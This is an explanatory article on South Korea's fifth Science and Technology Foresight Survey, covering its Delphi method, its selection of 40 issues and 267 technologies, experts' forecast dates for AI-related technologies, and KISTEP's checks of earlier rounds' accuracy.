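# KISTEP's Fifth Science and Technology Foresight Survey and Its AI Forecasts to 2040

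## What the survey was and why Korea ran it

The South Korean government carried out its fifth Science and Technology Foresight Survey in 2015 and 2016 and published it in 2017. The survey looks ahead to 2040. Its organizers described how society might change, picked 40 issues that seemed likely to matter, and listed 267 technologies. They then asked thousands of Korean experts when each technology would work. A companion study examined when 24 innovations, including self-driving cars, household robots and AI assistants, would start to spread quickly through society.

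A national foresight survey covers every field of science and technology. Governments fund such surveys because they must divide research money today among projects that may take decades to produce results. Japan's series is older than Korea's. The Japanese science ministry's policy institute, NISTEP, has surveyed experts about every five years since 1971, according to its 2019 announcement of the eleventh round, *「第11回科学技術予測調査」の公表について*. That round asked experts about 702 research topics in two successive questionnaires. Much like the Korean survey, it asked both when a technology would work and when society would adopt it.

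### The institute and the law

The Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP) runs the Korean survey for the science ministry. KISTEP says its main functions include allocating and coordinating the government's research budget, evaluating research programs, and conducting feasibility studies for new ones. The same institute therefore studies which technologies are coming and helps decide which ones the government will fund.

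The government split KISTEP off from the Science and Technology Policy Institute (STEPI) in 1999 because of conflicts between ministries, according to Liang (梁曉昀), a researcher at National Taiwan University. The legal basis for KISTEP's role in foresight is the Framework Act on Science and Technology of 2001. Article 13 requires the government to forecast regularly how science and technology will develop and how society will change, and to use the results in its science policy. The survey has taken place every five years since then. Choi and Choi (2015), writing from inside KISTEP, explain in *Foresight for Science and Technology Priority Setting in Korea* that the ministry is responsible for the survey and the institute conducts it.

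Korea ran a survey in 2015 because one was due. The government also needed material for its fourth S&T Basic Plan, the national science and technology plan for 2018 to 2022.

Noh Do-young, who chaired the survey's expert committee, gave a more anxious reason in the preface to *기술이 세상을 바꾸는 순간* ("The Moment Technology Changes the World"), a 2017 booklet for the general public from the Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning. Noh wrote that Korea had grown rich by catching up with others and had now lost the advantages of a follower. China was taking business from Korean shipbuilding, steel and petrochemicals and closing in on phones and semiconductors. By estimating when a technology still in development would spread, a government could time its investment better and prepare for any harm.

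### How a Delphi survey works

All the Korean surveys use the Delphi method, in which the organizers give the same experts the same questionnaire at least twice. Before answering again, the experts see a summary of the group's first answers and may change their own.

In an invented example, seven roboticists estimate the year in which a robot will be able to clear a dinner table. They answer 2022, 2024, 2025, 2026, 2028, 2032 and 2040. The organizers find the median, or middle answer, which is 2026, and the range of the middle half of the answers, which is 2024 to 2032. They send these figures back to the roboticists. Five keep their dates, and the two most skeptical move theirs earlier, one from 2032 to 2029 and the other from 2040 to 2030. The organizers publish the median, which is still 2026, though the middle half of the answers now runs only from 2024 to 2029.

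A single extreme answer cannot pull the median far, so the first result would have been the same if the last roboticist had written 2140. The narrower spread is harder to interpret. It shows that the seven agree more than they did, perhaps because the skeptics learned something, or perhaps only because they gave way.

The ministry presents its tipping-point results as box plots, with the median as the forecast and a box around the middle half of the answers. It says the lines on either side of the box take in 99.3 percent of all responses, which is true if the answers follow a bell curve. Guesses about when a technology will arrive may not follow one, since they can't fall before the present but can extend far into the future.

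KISTI, Korea's public institute for science information, has questioned the method's accuracy. In *빅데이터와 AI기술로 미래 10대 유망기술 예측* (2020), a press release for a rival forecasting model that uses deep learning, KISTI put the accuracy of Delphi-type forecasts at thirty-odd percent worldwide. It presented that figure as common knowledge, but KISTEP found a much higher rate when it checked its own early rounds.

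### Five rounds, 1994 to 2016

Korea made one attempt at foresight before its regular surveys began in 1994. In 1971, at the science ministry's request, a government research institute and the Korean society for future studies completed a study of Korea in the year 2000. The table's dates and technology counts come mainly from *韩国科学技术预测调查及其对我国的启示* (Jin and Fang, 2018), a Chinese study of what China might learn from the Korean surveys. The last column gives the number of experts who answered the second questionnaire.

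| Round | Year | Period covered | Future technologies | Experts, second questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1994 | 1995–2015 | 1,174 | 1,198 |
| Second | 1999 | 2000–2025 | 1,155 | 1,444 |
| Third | 2004 | 2005–2030 | 761 | 3,322 |
| Fourth | 2011 | 2012–2035 | 652 | 5,450 |
| Fifth | 2016 | 2016–2040 | 267 | 3,621 |

The first survey was part of Korea's effort to catch up with the advanced nations. In 1992 the government launched a large research program to bring Korean science up to the level of the G7 countries, and a year later its research budget passed one trillion won for the first time. STEPI's *제1회 과학기술예측조사(1995∼2015)* (1994) gives entry into the ranks of the advanced nations as the survey's background. Scientists and engineers brainstormed the list of technologies field by field, from information and electronics to astronomy.

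In 1999 the organizers lengthened the horizon from 20 years to 25, which made comparison with foreign surveys easier. They also wanted to know how far Korea lagged behind more developed countries, so that the government could set priorities.

In the third round, the organizers changed the order of work by starting with the needs of individuals, society, the nation and the world, then looking for technologies to meet them. Policy makers and social scientists joined the scientists, and the team wrote scenarios of future education, health, labor and security. In 2007 KISTEP revised the results to fit the second S&T Basic Plan more closely.

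By the fourth round, this approach dominated. Choi and Choi report that 601 of the 652 technologies addressed a social need, while the other 51 came from progress in science itself. The organizers also asked about harmful side effects for the first time, and they checked how many forecasts from the first two rounds had come true.

The main addition of the fifth round was the tipping point, the moment when a technology starts to spread quickly. The organizers also analyzed keywords in 26 million items from the Korean media and rated each technology for novelty and uncertainty. Jin and Fang say the round was also the first to sort trends under the headings of society, technology, economy, environment and politics. Choi and Choi's diagram of the fourth round already has nearly the same five headings, so this claim is doubtful.

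The two accounts also disagree about how many rounds the early surveys had. Jin and Fang write that the first three used a single Delphi round, although a Delphi survey normally has at least two. Choi and Choi give respondent numbers for two rounds in every survey from 1994 on, and as KISTEP staff they are the more reliable source.

### AlphaGo and the fourth industrial revolution

The fifth survey was about half finished when artificial intelligence became front-page news in Korea. In a match in Seoul from March 9 to 15, 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. On March 17 the government announced that it would invest about one trillion won in AI over five years.

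In December a group of ministries followed with a long-term plan for an "intelligent information society". They defined intelligent information technology as AI combined with data technologies (connected devices, cloud computing, big data and mobile networks) to give machines the human abilities to perceive, learn and reason. They presented the plan as Korea's response to the "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, had popularized that January. The ministry describes this revolution as a fundamental change in industrial structure that occurs when intelligent machines raise productivity.

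Work on the survey began in 2015, and AI was on the official agenda by then, so the dates do not support the idea that AlphaGo put AI into the survey. On September 11, 2015, six months before the match, the Technology Assessment Committee, a government committee that studies the social effects of new technologies, held its first meeting of the year. Its members had a thick AI reader at the meeting. *인공지능 자료집* (2015) collects ten reports from Korean institutes, the oldest from August 2010. That report already described Korean AI as stalled and heavily dependent on foreign technology, and said the country had no broad research group in the field.

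The idea of estimating when tipping points will occur also came before the match. The World Economic Forum published a list of 21 tipping points in 2015, and the ministry cites it as a precedent.

KISTEP polled experts on the tipping points from October 6 to October 31, 2016, and again from November 21 to December 12. The experts therefore made all their forecasts for AI assistants and household robots more than half a year after Lee's defeat, when the government had already announced its investment. The match may have made them more optimistic, but there is no way to measure any effect because no earlier Korean round had asked about tipping points.

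The booklet's two forewords and its first two chapters, which set out the purpose and method of the tipping-point study, refer repeatedly to the fourth industrial revolution but never mention AlphaGo. Choi Yang-hee, the science minister, opens with the fourth industrial revolution. The introduction compares it to an exam that will decide a person's life, and says Korea must adapt or be weeded out.

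Such language was spreading through Korea's public research institutes at the time. KISTI holds a seminar on promising technologies every year. The theme in September 2016 was technology for start-ups, according to KISTI's announcement, *주목받는 미래유망기술과 사업화 아이템은?* (2016). In November 2017 it was the fourth industrial revolution, according to KISTI's *주목받는 4차 산업혁명 미래유망기술 사업화 아이템은?* (2017). The foreword to *글로벌 ICT 선도를 위한 R&D 기획역량 제고* (2017), from ETRI, the state electronics institute, begins with the statement that the age of the fourth industrial revolution has arrived. The ministry wrote its booklet during this shift, and the framing may reflect the mood of early 2017 more than anything in the questionnaires.

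### Committees, publications and a disputed date

Three committees of outside experts guided the survey. The overall committee reviewed the main decisions and results. The future forecasting committee, which included both social and natural scientists, dealt with trends, issues and social needs. The future technology committee, made up entirely of science and technology experts, selected the technologies. Jin and Fang count three forecasting panels and six technology panels, fewer than in the fourth round, which had 16 for technology alone. They think the simpler structure made it easier to work on technologies that span several fields.

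The social scientists thus helped decide which problems mattered, but they were not on the committee that chose the technologies. They also did not supply the dates for the tipping points, because KISTEP sent that questionnaire to experts in science and technology.

The survey produced several publications, and they differ in what they cover:

- A first-year report of 309 pages came out in 2016.
- The full Korean report of 2017 runs to 453 pages and contains the 267 technologies.
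- An English summary of 67 pages, also dated 2017, has the title *Discovering Future Technologies to Solve Major Issues of Future Society*.
- The public booklet of spring 2017, which the ministry offered as a free download, deals with the 24 innovations and their tipping points.

The Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning commissioned the survey and issued the booklet. In July 2017 the new government of President Moon Jae-in renamed the ministry the Ministry of Science and ICT, which is the name on the English summary.

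Sources also disagree about the survey's year, for reasons unrelated to the change of name. Jin and Fang date the fifth survey to 2016, while Liang gives 2017. The work ended in 2016, which is also the first year of the forecast period, and the full report appeared in 2017. Jin and Fang list 2016 as the year of publication, which is too early, since the last experts returned their answers in the middle of that December. They also date the fourth survey to 2011, but the cover of its report, *제4회 과학기술예측조사* (2012), is dated February 2012.

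## From social trends to 40 issues and 267 technologies

To draw up its list of technologies, KISTEP's team first collected worldwide trends, worked out what problems and changes they might bring to Korea, and asked what people would need as a result. It looked for technologies only after these steps. Committees made the main decisions, and computers sorted the trends, the news and the research literature.

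### Forty trends and five megatrends

The team started with well-known Korean and foreign reports on future trends that had come out since the fourth survey and covered every field. According to the ministry's booklet, it sorted their contents under five headings: society, technology, economy, environment and politics. The headings were broad, with "society" including education, health and ways of thinking, and "politics" ranging from international organizations to privatization. The team then merged overlapping entries, which left 40 trends for the world up to 2040.

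Choosing the reports and deciding which trends were really the same took human judgment. The next step was partly statistical. Jin and Fang write that the team measured how the trends were related and used cluster analysis, a technique that puts similar items together, to arrive at five megatrends:

- Human empowerment (9 trends) includes longer lives, a stronger position for women, new materials, and AI and automation.
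- Innovation through hyperconnection (4 trends) is about the linking of people, devices and data, and its effects on politics.
- Deepening environmental risk (5 trends) covers food, energy, water, natural disasters and ecosystems.
- Growing social complexity (10 trends) ranges from inequality and terrorism to Korean unification and the side effects of technology.
- Restructuring of the economy (12 trends) includes the rise of China, slow growth in rich countries and structural change in jobs.

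The ministry concedes in the booklet that nobody knows whether all of this will happen in 20 or 30 years.

### Cutting 100 issues to 40

A trend is a general direction, such as the growth of AI and automation. A key issue is a more specific problem or change that may follow from it, such as robots becoming common in homes. The team identified about 100 candidate issues by projecting the trends forward and analyzing their likely effects.

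It then used a questionnaire and quantitative analysis to choose 40 issues. Jin and Fang do not explain what the analysis measured or how much weight the questionnaire carried, so it is hard to tell how much the choice depended on the analysis. The forecasting committee, which included natural and social scientists, reviewed the choice. The organizers also gathered opinions online from companies, researchers and citizens.

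The survey lists 40 trends and 40 issues, but the contents of the two lists differ. For example, structural change in jobs is a trend but has no issue of its own.

In Liang's list, 18 issues are short-term, 8 are long-term and 14 are both. Liang gives no dividing year for the issues, but "short-term" means up to 2025 for the technologies and probably for the issues too.

### Six groups from 26 million news items

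The survey's largest calculation used 26 million Korean media items. Jin and Fang say the items covered the previous four years, and the caption of a network diagram in Liang's article gives the period as 2012 to 2015. The team analyzed the keywords as a network and tracked changes over time.

In a typical keyword network, a program links two terms if they often occur in the same articles. If many articles about drones also mention parcels and accidents, those three terms form a cluster without anyone having to group them beforehand. Analysts can repeat the calculation for each year to see which links are getting stronger.

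Liang writes that network analysis connected the 40 issues and produced six groups, which the survey also used to arrange its technologies.

| Issue group | Key issues | Future technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Social infrastructure | 6 | 51 |
| Ecosystem and environment | 8 | 59 |
| Transport and robots | 7 | 43 |
| Medicine and life | 7 | 47 |
| Manufacturing and convergence | 5 | 48 |
| Information and communication | 7 | 39 |

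The technology counts add up to 287 because 20 of the 267 technologies appear in two groups.

Some of the groupings make little sense by subject. Gender equality is in the group for transport and robots, and the shift from family to individual living is under information and communication. A committee sorting the issues by hand would probably not have put them there, so the calculation seems to have had real influence on the groupings.

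### From needs to technologies

The team next worked out the social and economic needs that each issue might create. It then used maps of science to find research that could meet those needs. A program analyzed scientific journals over time to show which fields were related, how they had developed and where new technologies were emerging. The maps could show where research was active, but people still had to decide whether that research would meet a need.

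That was mainly the job of the technology committee, which had no social scientists. A future technology had to be specific, achievable by 2040, and likely to have a major effect on Korea's science, society or economy.

The organizers also standardized the names and descriptions and defined more of the technologies as whole systems, which may help explain why the list is less than half as long as the fourth survey's. Ahn (2017), in *Analysis of Future Geoscience and Mineral Resources Technologies in Korea and Japan*, gives several examples from the full report, including an earthquake warning system that raises the alarm before strong shaking arrives and takes account of the condition of buildings and other facilities. This system fits the issue of reducing damage from disasters.

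Other entries are harder to connect with a social need. The transport and robots group includes a rest stop for space tourists, which at least fits one of the 40 issues, the growth of the aerospace industry. But Ahn also found a project under information and communication to discover what dark matter and dark energy are, which matches none of the 40 issues. Scientists' own ambitions evidently still influenced the list, although the survey was supposed to start from society's needs.

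### Where AI appears

One trend is named after AI, but none of the 40 issues has AI in its title. The trend's entry lists progress in robotics and AI, wider use of drones, intelligent transport systems, and "the automation of machines and human control". In Korean, the last phrase could mean either control by humans or control over humans, and the table has no explanation.

Several other trends bear on AI:

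- The expansion of human abilities includes better machine translation and machines that strengthen what people can do.
- The digital network society brings "virtual intelligent spaces", smart cities and cybercrime, and a related trend covers improvements in data processing.
- Electronic democracy includes decision-making systems that draw on collective intelligence.
- International conflict includes fears of robot war, in the same entry as nuclear war.
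- The side effects of technology include its growing misuse.
- Structural change in jobs means high structural unemployment, underemployment and economic growth that creates no jobs.
- A new pattern of manufacturing includes the faster arrival of the fourth industrial revolution.

The issues mostly involve AI through machines, networks and data. The table includes issues whose titles do not mention AI but in which it is likely to play a large part.

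| Key issue | Group | Time label |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless technology improves logistics | Transport and robots | Short-term |
| Automation spreads, with side effects | Transport and robots | Short-term |
| Household robots become common | Transport and robots | Long-term |
| Warfare changes, with units of unmanned vehicles | Transport and robots | Long-term |
| IT crime | Information and communication | Short-term |
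| Dictators emerge through hyperconnection | Information and communication | Short-term |
| Data spreads fast and information circulates on a large scale | Information and communication | Short-term |
| People connect in virtual space | Information and communication | Both |
| The education system is reformed | Information and communication | Both |
| Devices communicate intelligently with each other | Information and communication | Both |
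| Traditional manufacturing is transformed | Manufacturing and convergence | Both |
| Use of information from the nervous system | Medicine and life | Long-term |

These titles are approximate because they come from Liang's Chinese version. Liang writes of the "marginal effects" of automation, which is probably a mistranslation of "side effects". Liang also has a title about improving social infrastructure and social benefits. This must be the same issue that Ahn, who worked from the Korean report, describes as growing public concern about safety infrastructure. The word "dictators" may also be an inexact translation.

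### Following automation through the survey

The spread of automation shows how the method worked and where it had trouble. It begins as part of the AI and automation trend, under human empowerment. It then becomes a short-term issue that covers both benefits and side effects. In the news network, it falls in a group with transport and robots, which has 43 technologies.

Liang's example from the group is an underwater rescue robot. Its description starts from rescuers' need for a robot that can work underwater after a disaster at sea. Liang also mentions an exploration robot that can get past obstacles and a robot that adapts to adverse conditions, but doesn't say which group they belong to. Ahn describes robots for places with extreme cold, pressure or heat. All these robots would do work that is dangerous or impossible for people.

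They are good reasons to want automation, but they don't address its side effects. A driver who loses a job to a driverless truck may need retraining, another job or an income. A committee of engineers and scientists cannot easily translate those needs into a list of technologies, and none of the technologies that Liang or Ahn names would meet them. But Ahn was looking only for technologies related to geoscience, and Liang gives only a few examples from each group. Liang also matches technologies to groups of issues, not to single issues, so the rescue robot may have come from a different issue, such as reducing disaster damage.

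### The risks that are missing

None of the 40 issues concerns people losing control of AI or accidents caused by it. They cover misuse only indirectly, through IT crime, unmanned military units and dictators who benefit from hyperconnection.

Several of the key issues concern the dangers of technology, including nuclear safety, food safety, the safety of new materials and nanomaterials, and the use of vaccines as weapons. The organizers did not make the dangers of AI a key issue, although "human control" and the misuse of technology had both come up among the trends.

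The titles don't show in detail what the survey covered. Jin and Fang say it also considered the possible harmful effects of technologies, so AI accidents or misuse could have come up under a particular technology. But neither accidents nor misuse was among the 40 problems and changes that the search for technologies started from.

KISTEP (2018) also put "artificial intelligence security technology" on its list of ten emerging technologies. The term covered AI that finds weak points in computer systems and blocks attacks, as well as technology for monitoring AI itself. KISTEP expected it to help address the unfair use of AI and malfunctions, and to help prevent accidents. AI has also become more prominent in the foresight survey. One of the five megatrends in the seventh survey is "AI·digital transformation and technological innovation", according to Asia Business Daily's *'AI, Climate, and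 Demographic Cliff' Approaching Simultaneously* (2026).

### Social needs and old news

There is a good case for starting from social needs. Scientists who brainstorm about the future of their own field, as they did in the first Korean survey, may well list what they would like to work on, but a government that spends public money also has to ask who would benefit. Korea had started from social needs since its third survey, and Choi and Choi argue that this strengthened the link between science and society. Social scientists and citizens can also contribute, since they can judge which problems matter without technical expertise.

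Starting from social needs works less well for a technology with many uses, because some needs appear only after the technology does. Hardly anyone needed protection from faked voices before computers could imitate them. Japan's experience suggests the same. NISTEP writes that the Japanese surveys turned from technology-led forecasts to social needs around 2000. By the eleventh survey, NISTEP thought the relationship between science and society had become too complex to start from social needs alone. It developed one picture of the society people wanted and another of where science was going, then combined them.

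Using old news raises a different problem, because newspapers report what worries people at the time, and an analysis of them may favor those worries over less familiar ones. The years 2012 to 2015 included the sinking of the Sewol ferry, which killed 304 people in 2014, and an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in 2015. Disaster response and new infectious diseases are both among the 40 issues. Although the survey was meant to look 25 years ahead, 32 of the 40 issues are at least partly short-term. The news sample also ended before the AlphaGo match, so it missed the surge of Korean interest in AI.

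This objection is only partly convincing. Jin and Fang list the news analysis separately from the selection of the 40 issues, and Liang connects the network with the grouping. The news may therefore have influenced the groups more than the issues. The experts had also lived through the same events and might have chosen the same issues without a computer. And a current worry can turn out to be a good forecast, as Covid-19 showed in 2020.

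News may still be a poor guide to which parts of life will matter. Kim and Lee's *Forecasting the Future Korean Society* compared keywords related to the future in Korean news articles and academic papers. The economy, politics and technology ranked highest in the news, while feeling, working and living ranked highest in the papers. The fifth survey used scientific journals to look for technologies and the news to connect social issues. Kim and Lee studied a different collection of texts, so their result cannot prove that jobs were missing from KISTEP's list because of its use of news. But it suggests that a broader set of sources might have given work more prominence.

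The government was studying jobs in a separate project at the time. *Comparison on technology foresight studies by Korea government* (Yoo and Ahn, 2017) describes a series of five popular books about Korea in ten years' time, for which KISTEP coordinated the forecasting. One of the 2017 volumes is entirely about future work. It sets out 11 abilities that people will need alongside intelligent machines and recommends changes to education, company culture and the social safety net. Yoo and Ahn, who both worked at KISTEP, left the foresight survey out of their comparison because they thought it focused too narrowly on listing promising technologies and predicting when they would arrive.

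## When experts expected the 267 technologies to work

KISTEP asked experts in science and technology about the 267 technologies in a two-round Delphi survey. The first round had 4,133 respondents and the second had 3,621. Jin and Fang write that the respondents came from companies, universities and research institutes, and ranged in age from their twenties to over sixty. Some had done research for less than five years.

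These totals are large, but they cover 267 technologies. If each expert had dated only one technology, each date would rest on about 14 answers. The separate tipping-point poll received far more answers per item. According to the ministry's booklet, 2,691 respondents gave 5,158 answers about 24 innovations, or about 215 per innovation.

### What the experts estimated

The experts estimated when each technology would work in Korea and when it would work abroad. They rated its importance for future society, Korea's competitiveness in it, its novelty and its uncertainty. They also chose the government policy that would help most and the kind of organization likely to lead the work.

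The main survey probably asked only when the technologies would work, not when society would adopt them. The fourth survey asked for both dates, according to its report, *제4회 과학기술예측조사*. For the fifth, Liang gives only technical dates, as does Ahn's 2017 paper, although it gives both kinds for Japan. KISTEP seems to have moved the adoption question to the tipping-point poll, which covered far fewer technologies but defined adoption much more precisely.

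In the sixth survey, the technical realization date is the point at which a technology is complete in the laboratory or its first prototype exists, according to *Analysis on Results and Changes in Recent Forecasting of Earthquake and Space* (Ahn, 2022). If the experts in the fifth survey understood the term the same way, a forecast about a robot would come true once a single one existed in a laboratory.

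### The dates and Korea's lag

| Expected to work | In Korea | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| By 2020 | 1 | 45 |
| 2021–2025 | 130 | 192 |
| 2026–2030 | 113 | 26 |
| 2031 or later | 23 | 4 |

The experts expected 91 percent of the technologies to work in Korea by 2030, and nearly 99 percent to work abroad by then. They expected only one to work abroad later than 2035, which must be the experimental fusion reactor, since Ahn lists it for 2037 abroad and 2039 in Korea. Solar power stations in space have the next-latest dates among the entries Ahn quotes, 2031 abroad and 2034 in Korea.

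The committee had left out anything it thought unachievable by 2040, which partly explains why the dates are so early. But it doesn't explain why they cluster in the first 15 years of the 25-year period. Either the committee preferred technologies that researchers were already working on, or the experts were optimistic.

The experts typically expected technologies to arrive in Korea three or four years later than abroad, as they did for 118 of the 267. They expected 13 to arrive in Korea and abroad at the same time, and 16 to arrive more than seven years later in Korea. Liang reports a delay longer than three or four years for 28.5 percent of the list, but it is unclear whether that figure includes the 16. The rest, about a sixth to a fifth of the list, presumably had a lag of one or two years.

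The same respondents estimated both dates, so the lag reflects how Korean experts saw their country's position. If they overrated foreign laboratories, the lag would be too long even with accurate dates for Korea.

### The AI technologies on the list

The table below includes only technologies that Ahn quotes with a date and that involve robots, automated monitoring or computer prediction. Ahn gives no foreign dates for them. Disaster technologies are heavily overrepresented because Ahn focuses on geoscience. The full list of 267 is in KISTEP's Korean report.

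| Technology | Expected to work in Korea |
|---|---|
| Drones that collect and send disaster information automatically | 2023 |
| Earthquake warning before strong shaking arrives | 2024 |
| Continuous disaster monitoring with several kinds of satellite | 2026 |
| Prediction of earthquake damage from data on faults and ground | 2028 |
| High-altitude monitoring of nature and infrastructure | 2028 |
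| Software that models weather, epidemics, the economy and people's movements together | 2030 |
| Intelligent robots for exploring extreme environments | Around 2030 |
| Robots that join together and separate by themselves | Around 2030 |

The 2023 date for the drones is an inference. Ahn's 2022 paper gives a range of 2023 to 2028 for four earthquake technologies, and the 2017 paper gives 2024, 2025 and 2028 for the three besides the drones, so the drones must be the technology expected in 2023.

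In this small sample, the experts expected machines to gather data first, make predictions from it a few years later, and act on their own in difficult places last. Each quoted entry is for a particular job rather than a general-purpose AI system.

Liang reproduces two charts that sort the technologies, the first by novelty and uncertainty. Farms run with cloud data and AI and the construction of smart electricity grids are both in the group that is highly novel but fairly certain, which Liang says needs heavy investment. Another 90 technologies, including bases on the moon and Mars, are both novel and uncertain, and Liang says they need strong government support.

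The second chart compares importance with Korea's competitiveness. The exploration robot that gets past obstacles and the robot that adapts to adverse conditions score high on both and belong to a "leading investment" group of 70 technologies. A method for interpreting large sets of genetic data and the system for predicting earthquake damage fall into the "pursuit investment" group, where importance is high but Korea's competitiveness is low. Ahn places the earthquake system among the top 20 candidates for concentrated funding.

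The experts thus saw Korea as strong in some types of robots and weaker in some types of data analysis, but a few examples are not enough to show that this pattern held across AI as a whole.

### More money, and who should lead

When asked what the government should do, 27.5 percent of the experts chose more investment, 22.8 percent infrastructure, 21.4 percent training, 18.7 percent wider cooperation and 9.5 percent better rules and institutions. Experts chose investment more often for technologies expected after 2025 (30 percent) than for earlier ones (25 percent). The preference for investment is not surprising, since the respondents included many researchers, who would receive some of the money.

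Experts expected research institutes to lead 44.2 percent of the time, companies 35.2 percent and universities 20.5 percent. Companies had the largest share, 46 percent, for technologies expected by 2025, while research institutes had just over half for later ones.

The early surveys give some reason to doubt this confidence in institutes. KISTEP found that, of the 470 technologies from the first survey that had been fully realized, companies had led 26.4 percent on their own and institutes 14.9 percent. Most of the others were joint efforts. In information, electronics and communications, companies alone had led more than half. The experts of 1994 had expected joint work by companies, universities and institutes to dominate, but it accounted for only 16.8 percent.

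### How accurate were the early surveys?

In the first half of 2010, a KISTEP committee of experts from eight fields checked the 1994 and 1999 forecasts for technologies expected to exist by 2010. It left out about ten technologies from each survey that it could not judge, for example because the wording was too vague.

| Result in 2010 | First survey (1994) | Second survey (1999) |
|---|---|---|
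| Technologies checked | 1,109 | 615 |
| Fully realized | 470 | 264 |
| Partly realized | 331 | 173 |
| Not realized | 308 | 178 |
| Success rate, counting partial realization | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| Success rate, full realization only | 42.4% | 42.9% |

Jin and Fang repeat the higher rates and conclude that the surveys were fairly accurate overall. But these rates include technologies that KISTEP labeled partly realized, meaning that only some of the elements in their descriptions existed. For example, a forecast of a robot that cooks and cleans would count as a success if the robot could only clean. If only fully realized technologies count, well under half the forecasts succeeded.

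Even the stricter rates ignore timing, so a technology forecast for 2000 that arrived in 2009 counts as fully realized. KISTEP also measured the gap between forecast and actual dates. For the first survey, 248 of the 470 fully realized technologies arrived within three years of the forecast date, or 22.4 percent of all the technologies checked. Allowing six years raises the figure to 34 percent. Both percentages may be slightly too low, because some technologies forecast for just before 2010 could have arrived soon after the check.

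This may explain the disagreement with KISTI, which put the accuracy of expert forecasts at thirty-odd percent. KISTI gave no source and did not say what it counted as accurate. KISTEP's own data give accuracy rates from 22 to 72 percent, depending on how fully a technology must be realized and how late it can arrive, so the two institutes may not disagree about the facts. They also had different interests, since KISTEP was judging its own surveys and KISTI was promoting its own model, for which it reported 86.7 percent accuracy. That model predicts which groups of research papers will grow strongly over seven years. This is a different task from predicting when a technology will arrive, so the model's score isn't comparable with either institute's figure for experts.

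### Which forecasts to trust

The details of the 2010 check are more useful for judging the AI forecasts than the overall rates. These success rates for the first survey include partial realization:

- Forecasts for the next five years succeeded 93.8 percent of the time, though there were only 16 of them. The rate was 82.6 percent for six to ten years ahead and 61.4 percent beyond that.
- In information, electronics and communications, the rate fell from 78 percent at six to ten years to 39.4 percent beyond ten. Only one of the 15 fields did worse at long range.
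- When the experts had little confidence in their dates, 62.4 percent of the technologies succeeded. In the second-highest of five confidence bands, 82.9 percent did. (The highest band contained a single technology.)

Respondents who claimed the most knowledge of a technology were less accurate than respondents as a whole. They predicted the date to within three years for 46.4 percent of the fully realized items, compared with 52.8 percent for the whole group. KISTEP concluded that it should reconsider analyzing the top specialists separately. Specialists may know the technical problems better but be too optimistic about their own field.

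KISTEP also thought that the spread of a technology was harder to forecast than its invention. In the first survey, the success rate fell steadily from 77.6 percent for forecasts about scientific principles to 68.3 percent for forecasts about widespread use. In the second survey, however, forecasts of widespread use succeeded slightly more often (70.8 percent) than forecasts of a first prototype (69.1 percent).

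Information technology did worse in the second survey. Only 39.4 percent of the items in electronics and information fully came true, and 34.3 percent of those in communications. In electronics and information, technical barriers made up 55 percent of the reasons KISTEP recorded for failure or partial success, and lack of money made up none. This gives little support to the experts of 2016, who mainly asked for more investment, although more money might have helped to overcome some of the technical barriers.

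Forecasts of this kind can also influence their own success, because governments use them to decide what to fund. The check shows little sign that this happened on a large scale. If funding had gone to the experts' priorities and been effective, the most important technologies should have succeeded much more often than the rest. In the first survey, technologies with the highest importance scores had a success rate of 71.4 percent, compared with 66.7 percent for those with the lowest.

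### From the survey to the Basic Plan

A decree under the Framework Act requires the government to reflect the survey's results in the S&T Basic Plan. Ministries must also use foresight results or surveys of technology needs to find core technologies for their own research programs. For the fourth plan, covering 2018 to 2022, KISTEP supplied the expected dates, importance ratings and experts' views on how to achieve each technology. Officials could easily use the two investment groups in the second chart to turn the ratings into budget priorities.

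The survey's effect on the plan is harder to establish. Liang regards the link between foresight and policy as a particular strength of the Korean system, but names no technology that entered the plan because of the survey. Jin and Fang finished revising their article in November 2017, before the plan came out, so they could only say that the plan would use the results. The forecast dates were also of limited use for the plan, because the experts expected just one of the 267 technologies to work in Korea by 2020. The plan would therefore mostly have paid for research on technologies expected to work near its end or later.

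### Later surveys

KISTEP's sixth survey, which the ministry published in 2022, looks ahead to 2045. It covers 241 technologies, including 41 in a new group for digital transformation, and gives tipping points for 15 innovations. The experts expected the United States to reach all 15 first.

Ahn's 2022 paper compares the fifth and sixth surveys, though only for earthquakes and space. Some dates that moved later in the sixth survey suggest that progress had disappointed the experts. In the fifth survey, they expected a high-altitude system for monitoring nature and infrastructure to work in Korea by 2028. The closest item in the sixth is a system of satellites and high-altitude drones that monitors the environment and issues disaster warnings automatically. It was expected in Korea by 2035, six years later than abroad. The two systems have different tasks, so the technology may not have slipped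 by the full seven years.

The forecast for robots also seems to have moved later. The sixth survey includes robots built into homes and other buildings for disaster response and housework. The experts expected them to work abroad in 2028 or 2029 and in Korea in 2032 or 2033. In the 2016 tipping-point poll, the experts expected household robots to be spreading already in Korea by 2028, although those robots did not have to be part of a building.

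The earthquake forecasts changed less. Experts in the fifth survey expected Korea to have a warning system in 2024, and those in the sixth expected a sensor network for responding to earthquakes and the disasters they cause in the same year. A platform that uses connected devices and AI to predict natural disasters and warn people was expected in Korea in 2025. Delays are clearer in Japan's surveys, where Ahn found that the forecast dates for many technologies moved four to ten years later between the 2015 and 2019 rounds.

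The seventh survey is under way and looks ahead to 2050. According to Asia Business Daily, KISTEP was due to present the survey's first-year results, on megatrends and a vision of the future, in May 2026.

Ahn's comparison does not mention a check of the fifth survey like the one in 2010. Many of the survey's forecasts can now be checked, since the experts expected 131 of the 267 technologies to work in Korea and 237 to work abroad by the end of 2025.

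## When AI products were expected to spread, and what happened

KISTEP also asked experts when 24 innovations would reach their tipping points, because a laboratory prototype changes little for most people. Several of those dates have passed, so what Korean experts expected of AI in 2016 can be checked fairly directly.

### The 16 percent rule

The rule comes from Everett Rogers, an American sociologist who studied how new products spread. Rogers divided the public into five groups by how soon they adopt something new: innovators (2.5 percent), early adopters (13.5 percent), the early majority (34 percent), the late majority (34 percent) and laggards (16 percent). KISTEP put the tipping point at 16 percent, where the early adopters end and the early majority begins.

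Rogers defined his groups as sections of a bell curve centered on the average date of adoption. The yearly number of new adopters rises fastest one standard deviation before that date, when almost exactly 16 percent have adopted. The threshold therefore has some mathematical basis if the technology follows the curve, but many products never reach 16 percent.

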